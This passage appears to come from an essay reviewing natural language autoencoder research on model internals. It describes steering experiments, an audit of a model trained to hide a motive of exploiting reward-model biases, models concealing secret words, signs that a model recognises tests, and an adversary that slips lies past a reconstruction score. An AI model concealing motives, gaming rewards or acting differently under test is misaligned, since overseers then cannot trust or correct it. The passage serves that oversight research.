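In the Dallas case, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. Suppose, to simplify, that a reconstructor rebuilds the same activations from either phrase. Both phrases then get the same score, even though only the first gives any hint of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The swap that produced "Sacramento" instead tested whether the Texas features do what the explanation implies.

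Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score is sensitive to truth. On average, deleting a true claim from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim also did more harm if the claim was related to the topic. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right activations, since true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does.

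This argument seems right about the score, but the texts can still be useful because an explanation often starts with knowing which state is active. If a text correctly identifies Texas, researchers know what to change, and the model's response to that change can complete the explanation.

### Edits, audits and hidden words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did change the model's states by editing the texts. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally did with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results, $\Delta$, to the model's activations $h$ at that point:

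$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its lines most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but instructions above the request showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

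Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and that the same edit could work in each case. They are right that the experiment doesn't decide between these. But someone who wants to know why the model gave an even number may not need to decide. They have learned that the state carrying information about the reward made a difference, which is an explanation by Woodward's standard. (The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.)

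The texts have also helped researchers find causes they hadn't suspected. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, and before anything in the question obviously suggested it. The researchers then suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

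A more systematic test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviour.

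According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of trials, even without access to the training data that had created the motive. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement on a task with a known answer, but auditors with the tool still failed in most trials.

The result also depended on favourable choices. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about reward models. It may have put some of that knowledge into its texts instead of reading it from the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its texts mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

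Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran another test with known answers. They took models trained to conceal a secret word and generated texts describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's. The texts revealed the secret word for most of the models. A reader can check such a result immediately, unlike a text about why a model did something.

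### Which claims deserve trust

One reasonable rule is to trust an interpretability tool less the more complicated it is. A verbalizer is a language model about as hard to understand as the model it describes, and it can invent details such as quotations. A simple tool that only adds up activations, for example to detect whether a text is in French, can't do that, though it can still be wrong.

Complexity is only a rough guide, though, because simple, readable evidence can also support a false claim. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two numbers, they looked at passages that activated one feature and at first concluded that it responds to any sum ending in 5. They then examined its response to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw that it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The verbalizer is far more complicated, but its texts about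 Russian led to a correct prediction about the training data.

It therefore makes more sense to base trust on whether someone can test the particular claim, and on how it did in the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to several recent arguments that claims in interpretability should be falsifiable and reproducible. By this standard, a single text can contain claims that deserve very different amounts of trust:

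| Claim in a text | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The passage mentions a carrot | Read the passage |
| The model has already settled on "rabbit" as its rhyme | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" and see how the line ends |
| The model believes that someone is testing it | No direct test |

The last kind of claim matters most for safety, since a model might behave better during a test than in normal use. In one test of whether Claude deletes important files while writing code, the verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had recognised the test in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote this. The figure was below 1% for real conversations. It fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they changed the model's internal states.

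These experiments are good evidence that some state in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but weaker evidence that this state is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responds only to artificial prompts or benchmark formats would change in the same way. To tell which description is right, researchers would need realistic tests and artificial-looking conversations from real use, where the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

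Šekrst and Geld also suggest an easy first check for claims about what a state does: edit the claim and see whether the rebuilt activations change. If the activations stay the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the activations change, researchers can apply the difference to the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

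The check has to come from outside the pair that produced the text. Dingeto simulated an adversary that rewrites a text to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, and it avoided about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. A separate, much simpler detector still ranked true claims above lies about 95% of the time for a small model that Dingeto had trained to keep certain facts easy to read from its activations. For a comparison model without this training, the detector did no better than chance.
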